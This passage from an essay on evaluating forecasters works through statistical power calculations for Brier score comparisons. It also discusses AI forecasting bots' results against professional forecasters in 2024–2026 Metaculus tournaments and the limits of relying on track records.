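Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is really 0.02 better than another's, on average, on the same questions. This was the gap that Bastani and colleagues reported between superforecasters and the best language model in October 2025. Suppose also that the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. A test at the 5% level wrongly finds a difference between two equal forecasters one time in twenty. For an 80% chance of detecting the real difference, the number of questions must be about

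n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15 / 0.02)² = 21² = 441

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call the *power* of the test. With only 100 questions, the power is about 27%, so the test would usually fail to detect the better forecaster. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions. Comparing two forecasters who rarely disagree takes fewer, because the standard deviation of the difference is smaller.

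The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Ten questions about interest rates in the same month are not, since a forecaster who misjudges inflation may get all ten wrong. If questions come in groups of m, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the questions come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the number needed rises by a factor of 3.7, from 441 to about 1,630. ForecastBench's data questions raise this problem because each can require up to eight forecasts about the same series.

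Long-range forecasters can't collect enough outcomes in time to be useful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. By mid-2025 it could score 38 near-term questions, on which the two groups did about equally well. With a standard deviation of 0.15, 38 questions give 80% power only for differences of about 0.07 or more, so a difference of 0.02 could easily go undetected. Detecting it with the same power would take 441 questions, or about 35 years at 38 questions every three years, and those would still be near-term questions. A single forecast about human extinction gives a forecaster at most one outcome to score.

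### AI systems in live tournaments

The best AI systems now score about as well as strong human forecasters in live tournaments, where outcomes can't leak into the forecasts because they haven't happened yet. Metaculus scores a team of the ten best bots against a team of ten professional forecasters, whose forecasts it hides from the bots. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals |
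|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring.

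These results don't establish that the two teams are equally good. The spring comparison had 99 questions and a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. Detecting a true gap of 1.25 points with 80% power would take around 1,650 questions, or nearly 17 tournaments of that size, and by then the bots would be different systems. Between January and July 2026, Cassi's developers changed how their system gathers and combines information, so even one company's record can cover several different forecasting systems.

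In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. A Hindustan Times article cautions that the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen similarly describes recent tournaments as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

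Outsiders know little about why the winning systems do well. In the spring bot tournament, the highest-placed bot with public code came 11th, and for the first time none of Metaculus's own bots reached the top ten. According to its public description, the winner, GreeneiBot2, gathers news from several services and combines repeated runs. Metaculus attributes this account to the developer and says it isn't claiming that any part of it explains the bot's success. Jeffrey Liang won the Cup with a system he says he built in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them, so it is doubtful that their proprietary data and elaborate designs gave them a decisive advantage.

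Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best?* compared 48 bot makers' survey answers with their bots' results. A survey like this can show that successful bots share a feature, but the developers who use it may also be more skilled or spend more on models. Removing the feature from one bot and rerunning that bot would better test whether the feature helps.

### Whether a good record is enough

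Results from the Good Judgment Project support clients who rely on a forecaster's good record without asking for reasons. Forecasters' accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with their accuracy in the next, and about 70% of superforecasters kept their status. According to Kokotajlo, a statistical model based on facts about the forecasters, such as intelligence, training and time spent deliberating, correlated at 0.64 with their accuracy. Past scores alone therefore predicted accuracy about as well as a detailed profile of the person. Forecasters who were accurate on some geopolitical questions also tended to be accurate on others, so the skill wasn't confined to one country or subject.

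A new question may still differ from those in the record, and then the reasons matter more. Most of the project's questions covered events between a month and a year away, and Kokotajlo warns that the results aren't direct evidence about forecasts over decades. Even a small change in the form of a question can affect accuracy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) describes a test FRI ran about a year earlier using conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. The AI systems of the time did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Newer systems may do better, but their good scores in ordinary tournaments don't establish whether they do. FRI is working on another test.

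A system that depends on market prices could fail in a similar way. Suppose a company asks a highly ranked system whether one of its suppliers will go bankrupt next year, and no market covers the supplier. If the system built its record by improving on market prices, it now lacks its main input. Its rationale might show that it depends on prices. In a case that Good Judgment quotes from the Financial Times, an AI system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". But a rationale could also leave the prices out, as Tom's left out the crowd's forecast. The company would learn more from the system's scores on past bankruptcy forecasts made without a market price, if there were enough of them.
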